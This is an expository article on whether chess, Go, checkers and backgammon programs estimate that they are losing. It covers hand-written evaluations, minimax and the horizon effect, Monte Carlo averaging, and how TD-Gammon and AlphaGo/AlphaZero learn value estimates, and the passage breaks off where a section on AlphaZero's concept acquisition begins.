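# Whether game-playing programs estimate that they are losing

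## What counts as a program's estimate that it is losing

Most strong programs for games such as chess, Go, backgammon and shogi (Japanese chess) compute a number for how good a position is for one side while choosing a move. Chess players using these programs often watch the number fall on the screen when a game goes badly. Whether a falling number means the program estimates that the program itself is losing depends on what "losing" means and what the number measures. Whether the program could be said to know that it is losing is a separate and harder question.

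### Positions, evaluations and networks

A position is everything about the state of a game that affects what can happen next. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists five parts of a chess position: where the pieces stand, whose move it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides the right to castle), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because the rules allow a draw after fifty).

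An evaluation is a number a program assigns to a position to rate how good it is for one side. Shannon's example adds up the usual values of one side's pieces (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), subtracts the opponent's total, and adjusts slightly for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side has. A side that has lost a rook for a knight scores about −2, measured in pawns. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration.

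A program searches by trying out future moves and carrying the evaluations it finds there back to the present position. Counting pieces without searching misleads in the middle of an exchange, because a side that has just captured a queen is nine points ahead only until the opponent recaptures. The score a chess player sees on screen normally comes from the search.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned through self-play, in which a program plays both sides and learns from the results. A single neural network produces both its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it picks each legal move, and its evaluation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) calls these two outputs the policy head and the value head. Developers train a value head to predict the result of the game. *Mastering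 Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and AlphaZero's value head estimates the average score to come.

A network's hidden state is the many numbers it computes between receiving the board and producing its output. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, uses a 15-layer network. Jenner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. These numbers have no labels, and some of them could amount to "White is losing" without any programmer having put that there.

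### Three things that "losing" can mean

In the strictest sense, a program is losing if it would lose with perfect play by both sides. Shannon pointed out that in a game without chance or hidden information, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. This is little help to real players, because working out the first move this way would mean going through some 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. But the results are known for chess positions with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase, which lists the result with best play for every position of up to six pieces. In other positions, unless its search finds a forced mate, a chess program can at best guess that it is losing in this sense. The sense hardly applies to backgammon, because with dice, even perfect play determines only the average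 result.

In practice people mostly mean the expected result: the average result of a position when stated players, who may err, play it out. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and keep the two ideas apart in their notation. They write *v*\*(*s*) for the outcome of position *s* under perfect play. For the average outcome *z* when a policy *p* chooses the moves of both sides, they write

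*v*<sup>*p*</sup>(*s*) = E[*z* | position *s*, all later moves drawn from *p*].

Ideally they would like to know *v*\*, they say, and in practice they estimate *v*<sup>*p*</sup> for their strongest policy.

The stated players can also be people. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater proposed valuing a type of position by its results in recorded master games, calculated as White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by all games. White scored +0.27 when a pawn ahead at move 20 and −0.21 when a pawn behind. These figures are rough because either side had a material advantage by then in only 98 of the 350 games, but the definition specifies whose results it averages.

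In modern engines, the assumed opponent is less obvious without reading the documentation closely. The documentation of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, ties an evaluation of +1.0 to a 50% chance of winning. The developers' note on the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), adds that the 50% holds for Stockfish playing against itself at one particular time limit. Before the change, the evaluation that matched a 50% chance of winning had risen from 1.13 pawns in June 2020 to 1.67 in July 2022. When a club player sees −1.0 on the screen, the number describes how the position would go for two copies of Stockfish. *Game Intelligence* (2023) criticizes engine evaluations more generally for assuming the engine as its own opponent and so leaving out the human side of the game.

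Draws complicate the estimate because positions with the same expected result can carry different chances of losing. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output of 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand games, which is an expected result of 0.557 if a draw counts as half a win. An expected result of 0.5 may describe a certain draw or an even chance of winning or losing. For Stockfish, an evaluation of 0.0 almost always means a draw.

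"It is losing" can also be a claim that the program has an internal quantity that tracks the true value or the expected result, meaning that the quantity rises and falls with it from position to position well enough to predict it. The quantity might be the evaluation on the screen or a pattern in the hidden state that nobody has ever displayed. This standard is easy to meet. Shannon's piece count meets it, since the side with fewer pieces usually loses. The quantity describes White's or Black's prospects, whether or not the program is playing that side, and Stockfish computes the same kind of number for a game between two strangers.

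### A won position with an expected result of 0.2

Suppose that perfect play wins a position, but only through a single move. The player to move finds that move 20% of the time and otherwise loses. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The true value is a win. The player's expected result is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

On AlphaZero's scale, where a loss counts as −1, the same player's expected result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while the true value is +1. Neither number is a mistake, though they have opposite signs. The player is not losing according to a tablebase, but is losing badly according to a record of the player's games.

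The expected result can change while the board stays the same. A player who finds the winning move 95% of the time has an expected result of 0.95. If the original player, who finds it 20% of the time, meets an opponent who fails to punish half of the wrong moves and loses those games, the expected result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Endings with one correct move are common in real play. Anderson and colleagues fitted a simple formula to how often people go wrong in small endings. In the formula, a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, where *c* is about 15 for amateurs on an internet server and about 100 for players in top international tournaments. If only one of 31 legal moves is right, the amateur has a one in three chance of playing it and the tournament player has a chance of about 77%. The formula describes averages over many positions, and in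 a few common endings the stronger amateurs blundered more often than the weaker ones.

A side that is lost, or can only draw, against perfect play may still have good prospects against an opponent who makes mistakes. The board game Nine Men's Morris is a draw with best play, and *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) works out which drawn positions give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong. Chess programmers mostly don't account for such mistakes. According to *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), they usually model the opponent as a copy of the program that never makes a mistake.

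A real network comes close to the invented example. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network, without search, fails to choose the winning move, even though that move ranks first at some intermediate layer. On average, the policy gave the winning move a probability of 16.9%. Although the positions are winning, the value head's average estimates were 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the winning move is played, its estimate for a win is 75.6%.

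Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure as an average. For any player, the value of a position is the mean of the values after each possible move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose that move. Using the network's own policy, they calculated a mean of 23.0% for the chance of a win, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. They conclude that the value head approximates the value of a position "under that kind of play" rather than its objective value.

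The value head learned from games in which the program did search, and Sandmann and colleagues report that on these puzzles search would put almost all its weight on the winning move. The 21.6% figure therefore looks much too low for the network with search, though it agrees well with the network's own move probabilities. "Leela" can mean the network with or without search, so whether the figure is accurate depends on which player is meant.

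### Seven questions to put to a program

Saying that a program estimates that it is losing bundles together several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is there such a quantity? In a program written by hand, anyone who can read the code can point to it. Finding it shows that the program computes something that falls when the position gets worse by the program's own standard. The standard itself may be poor.

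2. How did it get there? According to Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, IBM's team set the 8,150 parameters of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, without estimating them from game records, whereas AlphaZero's evaluation comes out of its own results. The origin indicates which kind of "losing" the number could stand for, since a number fitted to the results of certain players is an attempt at *their* expected result. The attempt may still fail, as the Leela puzzles show.

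3. Is it right? Tablebases can check an evaluation against true values. *Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) defines an error rate for this purpose: when one position is lost, and the evaluation rates it at least as high as another, how probable is it that the other is won? For expected results the check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the positions that a program rates at 20%, the stated player should win about one in five. Calibration alone is cheap, because a program that gives every position the overall average passes. Even a sharp and accurate number might be one that any good observer of the game could produce.

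4. Is it present where nobody asked for it? A move-only model is a network trained to predict the next move of recorded games, with no result or evaluation as a training target. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the hidden state, and see whether it recovers who is losing. Success shows that the information is there in a readable form. The network may make no use of it, and a powerful enough probe might work out the answer for itself from the placement of the pieces.

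5. Does it affect play? A causal test changes part of the hidden state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the quantity is doing some work. With programs that search, one has to be careful about what would count as an effect. The evaluation obviously influences the move, since the program compares evaluations to choose one. But take two pawns off every evaluation, from the program's own side, and a program that picks the highest will choose exactly the same moves. It can register a lost position and play on just as it would in a won one. Evidence that the *level* of the estimate matters has to come from something else, such as resigning or taking bigger risks.

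6. Is it about the program? The way to find out is to keep the board fixed and change the player. In the 20% example, an estimate about the program would rise if the program became better at finding the winning move, and would stay put if only other players improved. A second-order estimate, meaning an estimate of how reliable one's own evaluation is, would be further evidence. Self-play muddies this test. A value head that has only ever learned from one program's games will reflect that program's weaknesses, whether or not anything in the network distinguishes that program from other players. Language models, which can write "I am losing" in plain words, face the same test, as the first-person pronoun may come from the human game commentary they learned from.

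7. Does that amount to self-knowledge? No measurement settles this alone, because philosophers disagree about what self-knowledge requires. On an undemanding account, an accurate estimate of one's own prospects that also guides one's play might be enough. A stricter account would ask that the program represent the estimate as its own, and a program could pass every test of accuracy and influence on play without doing that.

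## Reading the estimate in programs written by hand

The programmer of a hand-written evaluation decides what goes into it. Shannon's formula for chess is short enough to set out in full, with Δ standing for White's number minus Black's:

*f* = 200 Δ*K* + 9 Δ*Q* + 5 Δ*R* + 3 (Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5 (Δ*D* + Δ*S* + Δ*I*) + 0.1 Δ*M* + …

*K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns. A doubled pawn shares a file with another pawn of its colour, a backward pawn is behind the pawns of its colour on adjacent files, and an isolated pawn has none on those files. *M* is the number of legal moves. The king gets 200 so that the formula also covers checkmate, and Shannon remarks that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 are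 his rough estimates. The dots stand for terms he left out, and his appendix lists candidates such as passed pawns, pins and attacks on the squares around the king.

Suppose the program plays White and has a king on g1, a knight on f3 and pawns on a2, f2 and g2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has 14 legal moves, Black would have 20 if it were Black's turn, and the pawn on a2 is isolated. Kings and pawns cancel out, which leaves

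*f* = 5(0 − 1) + 3(1 − 0) − 0.5(1 − 0) + 0.1(14 − 20) = −3.1.

The program is about three pawns behind by its own formula. Having a knight against a rook accounts for two, and the isolated pawn and the shortage of moves account for the rest. The formula can't show whether Black can force a win from here.

An exact evaluation would have only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon thought a practical one should have more, because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a win from a pawn ahead may be very difficult. Two players with unlimited intellect would have no use for this distinction. He imagined them surveying the pieces and then resigning or agreeing to a draw before anyone moved. The graded scale therefore allows for players who make mistakes, though Shannon didn't say how many mistakes, or which player makes them.

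His plan for the program also makes the estimate easy to find. He divides the work among ten routines, T0 to T9. T8 computes *f* for a given position, and T9 compares the results and picks the move. A reader can see how the program rates its position by printing the output of T8 or T9.

Chess programmers kept this general form for decades. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) writes it as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight, and describes choosing them by hand as laborious, since a change that fixes a fault in one part of the game may cause another elsewhere. The teams behind Deep Blue and Chinook (a checkers program) spent years on this work. Programmers often gave up accuracy to make the formula faster, so that the program could examine more positions, and relied on search to make up for the crude evaluation.

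### How minimax changes the number

The classic form of search is minimax. The program generates its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, and evaluates only the final positions. Working backwards, it takes the lowest evaluation on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The lowest evaluation following each move is +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White picks the first move and the position gets the value +1.

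This procedure can give a bad score to a position that looks level. In an invented example, material is even and the evaluation is 0. It is White's turn, and Black is attacking White's undefended rook and bishop. White can save one of them, or ignore the attack and take a pawn.

| White's move | Evaluation right after it | If Black takes the rook | If Black takes the bishop | If Black does something else | Lowest |
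|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the rook | 0 | not possible | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Save the bishop | 0 | −5 | not possible | 0 | −5 |
| Take a pawn | +1 | −4 | −2 | +1 | −4 |

A program that looked only at its own moves would take the pawn and report +1. If it also considers Black's replies, the best it can do is save the rook, and the score is −3. Between good players, being a bishop down for nothing is normally enough to lose. Both scores are for the same position, so a question about what the program estimates has to specify a search depth. For a program that searches, the most sensible estimate to use is the score it bases its move on.

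The tree grows quickly. Shannon estimated that three moves by each side would require about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work by skipping replies that can't change the result. In the table, once the program has found that saving the rook gives −3, it can drop "save the bishop" as soon as it finds the reply that gives −5. At best, according to Plaat, pruning cuts a million final positions to a thousand. The score is the same as with plain minimax, so pruning doesn't change what the estimate means.

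The score depends on minimax's assumption that the opponent is a copy of the program, or Deep Blue's "doppelgänger", as Igami puts it. It also depends on individual evaluations at the end of the tree, because minimax picks extremes instead of averaging. If the program overrates a single position and can steer towards it, that position's evaluation can become the score of the whole tree. In theory this can make a deeper search less reliable than a shallow one, though Plaat says that this rarely happens in practice.

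### Losses beyond the search depth

Chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s had a systematic error in their scores, which Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. The search has to stop somewhere, and a loss that comes after the stopping point doesn't enter the score. A program can therefore raise its score by inserting moves that delay the loss past that point, even if those moves weaken its position and don't prevent the loss.

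Programmers already had a way to deal with captures just beyond the stopping point, like those in the table. Shannon had proposed that the program keep searching, up to some limit such as ten moves, while a piece was attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defended it. Later programs examined the possible captures at the end of the main search, a stage called quiescence search. Quiescence search didn't help against threats that begin with a move other than a capture.

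Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the classic case. White's bishop stands on a4, and Black's pawns are about to trap it. The main search goes three plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes a pawn to c4, and the search finds that the bishop is lost. The program then tries pushing a white pawn to e5, attacking a knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats to b3. That is the third ply, so the quiescence search takes over and looks for captures that win the bishop. It finds none, because pawn to c4 isn't a capture, and the program scores the position as if White had lost only a pawn.

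On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program looks for another delay. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), White's rook then takes a bishop on d7, a knight recaptures, and the white bishop goes to b3 again. With Shannon's piece values, counting from before the first sacrifice, the program's score is −1 on the first turn and −3 on the second. Giving up the bishop at the start would have lost 3 points, ignoring any pawn it might capture first. After both delays, White has lost a pawn and exchanged a rook for a bishop, and will still lose the trapped bishop, for a total of −6.

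Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. He writes that for such a program "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". Someone watching the score during the first few of those moves would correctly conclude that the program estimated it was slightly worse off, but that estimate would be a poor guide to how the game was going.

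Gains in a program's estimate can also be illusory. In another of Berliner's positions, a white knight would be well placed on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. The program exchanges pawns and rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 on the fifth and last ply of the search, before Black's reply. The search reveals the mistake a move later, after the program has committed to the exchanges.

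The effect could also change the true value of the position. Friedel's article, first published in 1983, includes a position that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time would instead put four pawns in the way of White's bishop, one after another, to delay losing the rook, and the game would end in a draw. With faster computers and better search, programs no longer fail in that position. When Friedel tried to recreate the failure with a modern engine, the engine won even at a thousandth of a second per move.

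Berliner doubted that looking further ahead would really cure the horizon effect. Richard Greenblatt's chess program already checked its preferred line two plies deeper, which exposed one-move threats but could miss two-move ones. Berliner preferred to apply the same rules to the main search and the quiescence search, so that the program wouldn't miss a threat when it switched from one to the other. In 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still listed the horizon effect as an unresolved defect, in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

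### Averages of simulated games

This combination of search and a written formula failed in Go. Coulom explains in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that most Go positions are too unsettled for a program to stop searching and evaluate them, and that nobody had managed to write an accurate evaluation formula. A program can instead play the game out many times from the current position, partly at random, and average the results.

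Monte Carlo tree search does this while building a tree. In each simulation the program starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, usually choosing those that have led to good results for the player making them. It adds a new position to the tree, plays the rest of the game more or less at random, and records the result at every position it passed through. The estimate for a position is the average of the results recorded there. Coulom's Go program, Crazy Stone, averaged the final score in points. If a program records only wins and losses, the average is the share of simulated games won.

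In an invented example, a program uses ten simulations to choose between a quiet move and a threat. The threat wins if the opponent ignores it but loses to the one correct reply, which any decent player would find.

| Simulation | Program's move | Opponent's reply | Result | Won so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quiet | any | loss | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | threat | ignores it | win | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | threat | ignores it | win | 2 of 3 |
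| 4 | quiet | any | win | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | threat | right answer | loss | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | quiet | any | loss | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | threat | ignores it | win | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | threat | right answer | loss | 4 of 8 |
| 9 | quiet | any | loss | 4 of 9 |
| 10 | threat | right answer | loss | 4 of 10 |

The program's estimate for its position is 40%. It has won one of four games after the quiet move and three of six after the threat, so it chooses the threat. But it won none of the three games in which the opponent answered the threat correctly. Minimax would use the same results to value the threat at 0 and the quiet move at 25%, so it would value the whole position at 25%. The three wins against an opponent who overlooked the threat raised the estimate by 15 percentage points and changed the program's choice from the quiet move to the threat.

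More simulations reduce the error, because the program shifts the simulated opponent's choices towards replies that have worked. If the opponent finds the right reply in each of the next 94 games that begin with the threat, the false wins stay in the record, but the threat's average falls to 3 in 100.

Coulom measured the error on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself, comparing the average after a given number of simulations with a better estimate based on twice as many. The average was too low for the player to move by 5.84 points after 512 simulations and by 0.58 after 262,144. When the program has just made a threat, the player to move is the opponent, so a figure too low for the opponent is too high for the program. The value of the best-looking move was 12.7 points too high after 512 simulations, because with so few simulations the top move is often only the luckiest.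 Crazy Stone ended up using a mixture of the average and the value of the most-simulated move, which was 1.70 points too low at that stage. Coulom took his reference values from the program's own longer searches, so the figures show how fast the estimates settle, but not whether they settle on the right value.

AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with learned evaluations, made some strange moves in the fourth game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. After getting into trouble, it made threats at moves 87 and 161 that were easy to refute. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf attributes these moves to the averaging error. He argues that whether an opponent will answer a threat is a yes-or-no matter, which calls for minimax, and that averaging wrongly treated it as a chance event. His explanation fits the moves, but he offers no figures from AlphaGo's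 search to confirm it.

Refutable moves may also not be the main weakness of averaging. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes a method that mixes minimax values into the averages. The method was originally motivated by trap moves, and it did bring an advantage. But it didn't solve endgames in the board game Lines of Action any faster, and the researchers couldn't construct a position in another game, Breakthrough, that showed it dealing with a trap. In their experience, better simulated play handled traps well enough, and they suspected that minimax added short-term tactical information that long simulations miss.

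### Where the number gets its meaning

In all these programs, somebody designed the estimate and decided what it would mean. Shannon's −3.1 is in pawns because he gave a pawn the value 1. If he had multiplied every coefficient by ten, minimax would choose the same moves and the program would report −31. The share of simulated games won has a more definite meaning because it is an average result for specified players, but those are the partly random players in the simulations. Igami interprets Deep Blue's evaluation as the probability of winning, or some number that rises and falls with it. This reasonably describes the evaluation's purpose, but weights set by hand don't guarantee any particular relation between the score and the share of games won.

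Shannon's design has no special response to a bad score, and he counted freedom from "defeatism" in lost positions among a machine's advantages over people. Later programmers, including Deep Blue's, made their programs take extra time when the score dropped. Shannon also considered a higher-level program that would change the evaluation's coefficients according to how often the machine won. He thought this was possible, but the methods he knew of didn't seem very practical.

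## Tracing how an estimate is learned from game results

A program can also set the weights in its evaluation by playing games and correcting the weights afterwards. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM described a method that worked for checkers. He gave his program a list of properties that might matter in a position, and the program had to find out how much each one counted and whether it was good or bad.

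### Samuel's comparison of earlier and later scores

The evaluation was a weighted sum of terms, like Shannon's. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the position one turn earlier with the score that search now gave the current position. The later score was based on looking further ahead in the game. If it was higher, the program had probably underrated the earlier position, so the terms that had favoured that position deserved more weight, and if it was lower, the terms that had counted against the position deserved more. The program tracked how well each term's sign agreed with the direction of these corrections and used this to set the weights. It replaced terms that persistently did badly with terms from the reserve.

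These corrections didn't use the result of the game. Samuel had two versions of the program play each other: Alpha, which adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed too often (usually three times), the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

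An evaluation that learns only from its own later scores can be perfectly consistent yet unrelated to winning. In a footnote, Samuel gives the example of a program that counts the squares on the checkerboard. The count never changes, so the program never finds anything to correct. He prevented this by including a separate term for piece advantage that the program couldn't alter. He writes that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and get better and better at it. Samuel had therefore decided by hand that having fewer pieces counted as losing, and the program learned which other properties of a position went along with that.

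The program learned quickly but unsteadily. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Bad play by the opponent also misled the program, because a score can rise after a blunder even if the earlier evaluation was right. Samuel therefore had the program make smaller changes after a rise than after a fall. After those 28 games, it was described as "a better-than-average player".

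A weighted sum also can't express that something is good in one situation and bad in another unless the programmer adds a term for the combination, as Samuel did in some cases. His second paper on the subject, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports a new technique based on tables, which he considers much superior to the weighted sum, and better learning from published games.

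### Temporal differences in TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program whose last correction in each game uses the actual result. TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes a position and estimates the chances of four outcomes: a normal win for White or Black, or a gammon, which counts double, for either side. In training it played both sides and always chose the move with the best expected outcome for the player making it. Its weights were random at first, and its early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

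After each move, the program changed its weights *w* according to the formula

*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = α (*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) Σ<sub>*k*=1…*t*</sub> λ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*Y*<sub>*k*</sub>.

*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimate for the position at time *t*. The method is called temporal-difference learning after the difference between two successive estimates. The gradient ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*Y*<sub>*k*</sub> lists how much the estimate for position *k* would change if each weight went up slightly. The small number α sets the size of the steps, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game a correction reaches.

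Suppose that the estimate is White's chance of winning, and that a position rated 0.6 is followed by one rated 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, let an invented formula with two adjustable weights stand in for the network:

*Y* = 0.5 + *w*<sub>1</sub> × (White's exposed checkers) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (White's blocking points).

An exposed checker stands alone, and the opponent can hit it and send it back. A blocking point is a place where White has at least two checkers, so that Black can't land there. Let *w*<sub>1</sub> be 0 and *w*<sub>2</sub> be 0.05. The first position has one exposed checker and two blocking points, so its estimate is 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. In this formula the gradient for each weight is simply the number that the weight multiplies, here 1 and 2. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, the new weights are

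*w*<sub>1</sub> = 0 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) × 1 = −0.02,

*w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) × 2 = 0.01.

The same position now gets 0.5 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.50. Exposed checkers now lower the estimate, as they should. But blocking points have lost most of their value, only because White had two of them when the estimate fell. Another game can correct this. If a position with two blocking points and no exposed checkers, now rated 0.52, is followed by one rated 0.72, *w*<sub>2</sub> returns to 0.05 while *w*<sub>1</sub> stays at −0.02. A fall may also be due to an unlucky roll of the dice. It takes many games to distinguish the features that regularly precede a fall from those that were merely on the board.

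The 0.4 is itself only an estimate. At the end of the game, the program compares its last estimate with the result instead of with another estimate. If White loses straight after the position rated 0.4, the last difference is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. An evaluation that rated every position 0.5 would show no differences during the game, as would a count of the board's squares in checkers, but it would be off by 0.5 at the end.

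With λ = 0, the correction from the loss applies only to the last position, and the loss affects earlier positions in later games. With λ = 0.5, the position before the last also gets half the correction, and the one before that gets a quarter. With λ = 1, every earlier position gets the full correction. The position rated 0.6 then receives both differences, −0.2 and −0.4, which add up to −0.6. Apart from small changes in the weights along the way, this is the same as comparing 0.6 directly with the result.

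Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers at each location. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build blocking points. A weighted sum of the board inputs can express all of these strategies, and Tesauro reports that such a sum plays better than a typical human beginner. The network learned more complicated judgements after tens of thousands of games. For example, a point just outside a player's home area is valuable while the player's other checkers still have to pass it, but a liability once they are home.

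The best of these networks trained for 200,000 games and played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro gave those features to the self-taught network, it became much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. An earlier article, *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, describes the network without those features as having "zero knowledge built in", which isn't true of the master-level program because it used them.

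Tesauro found that the network's estimates of points won per game were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. The network still played at master level, where the choice of move often depends on smaller differences, because the positions a player can reach with one roll are very similar. It misjudges them all by about the same amount, so the errors cancel when it compares them. The error remains when the network estimates whether it is losing, because that depends on the value it gives a single position. A program can therefore choose excellent moves and still be noticeably wrong about how far ahead or behind it is.

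### Training AlphaGo's value network on separate games

For Go, Silver and colleagues compared the estimate directly with the final result. They recorded a position and the result *z* of the game it came from, and changed the weights θ of AlphaGo's value network in proportion to

(*z* − *v*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)) ∇<sub>θ</sub>*v*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*).

Here *v*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) is the network's estimate for position *s*. If the estimate is 0.6 and the player to move goes on to lose, the result is −1 and the difference is −1.6. The step then lowers the estimate for this position and for others that the network represents similarly.

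The first attempt used games between strong amateurs on an internet server. The data contained 29.4 million positions from only about 160,000 games, or some 184 per game. Successive positions differ by one stone, and all the positions in a game share one result. A network can therefore predict the results of its training games by memorising them, perhaps by linking an unusual group of stones in a corner to the winner. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games left out of training.

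Silver and colleagues solved this by generating a new set of more than 30 million positions, each from a different game. Two versions of AlphaGo's policy network supplied the moves. The first had learned to imitate human players, and the second had improved on it through self-play. For each game, the procedure was:

1. Pick a random move number *U* between 1 and 450.
2. Let the imitating network play the first *U* − 1 moves for both sides.
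3. Play one legal move at random.
4. Let the stronger network play the rest of the game for both sides.
5. Keep only the position right after the random move, together with the result.

The opening moves and the random move provide variety. Since the stronger network plays every move after the recorded position, the result is a fair sample of how that network does from there. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The two test errors aren't directly comparable, because the 0.37 comes from human games and the 0.234 from self-play. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which is a clearer sign that memorising had almost stopped.

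The value network learned from games that the stronger policy network played against itself without search, so it estimates the prospects of two players weaker than the complete AlphaGo. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as repeatedly playing out the position with that policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

Some of the value network's inputs helped it detect trouble. They included the number of free points next to each group of stones and the number of stones a move would capture. Another input gave the outcome of a ladder, a chase that can run across the board and end in the loss of a whole group. A short program computed that outcome by playing out the chase.

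### The training loss of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, the next version, started from random play and used no human games. It also replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that has two outputs, a design that Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, examines on small board games. A loss, in this context, is the quantity that training tries to make small. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it is

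*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − π<sup>T</sup> log *p* + *c*‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is the squared difference between the result *z* and the value head's output *v*. If the player to move lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 1.44 for an output of 0.2 and 0.16 for an output of −0.6.

The squared-error term determines what the output means. Suppose the player to move wins three games in ten from a position and loses seven, for an average result of −0.4. An output of −1 would match the result of most games, but its average squared error would be 0.3 × 2<sup>2</sup> = 1.2. An output of −0.4 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 1.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.7 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.84, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the value head towards the average result of the games it is trained on.

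The second term trains the policy. *p* is the network's probability for each move, and π is the probability that search gives the move. If search puts 0.8 on one move and 0.2 on another while the network gives each 0.5, the term is 0.69. It falls to 0.50 when the network matches the search. Training the policy also affects the evaluation, because the policy and value heads share most of the network. The value head can use patterns the network learned for choosing moves to judge who is losing.

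The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant *c*. Large weights make it easier to fit the quirks of individual games, so this penalty discourages memorising those games.

AlphaZero's loss function has the same parts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a chess training run in which recent versions of the program played the games, using 800 simulations per move. The developers took an average of about 30 positions or fewer from each game, again to limit overfitting. In 80% of the games, a side resigned when its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the program's estimate decided some of the results it then learned from. If it wrongly resigned in a certain type of position, the recorded losses would reinforce the mistake. The other 20% of games continued to the end regardless of the estimate, so their results could correct it.

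### When AlphaZero acquires material and king safety

This loss has no term for queens, pawns or an exposed king. Researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain, joined by the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined copies of the network saved over a million training steps to find out when such concepts appear. Each step adjusts the weights using 4,096 sampled positions.

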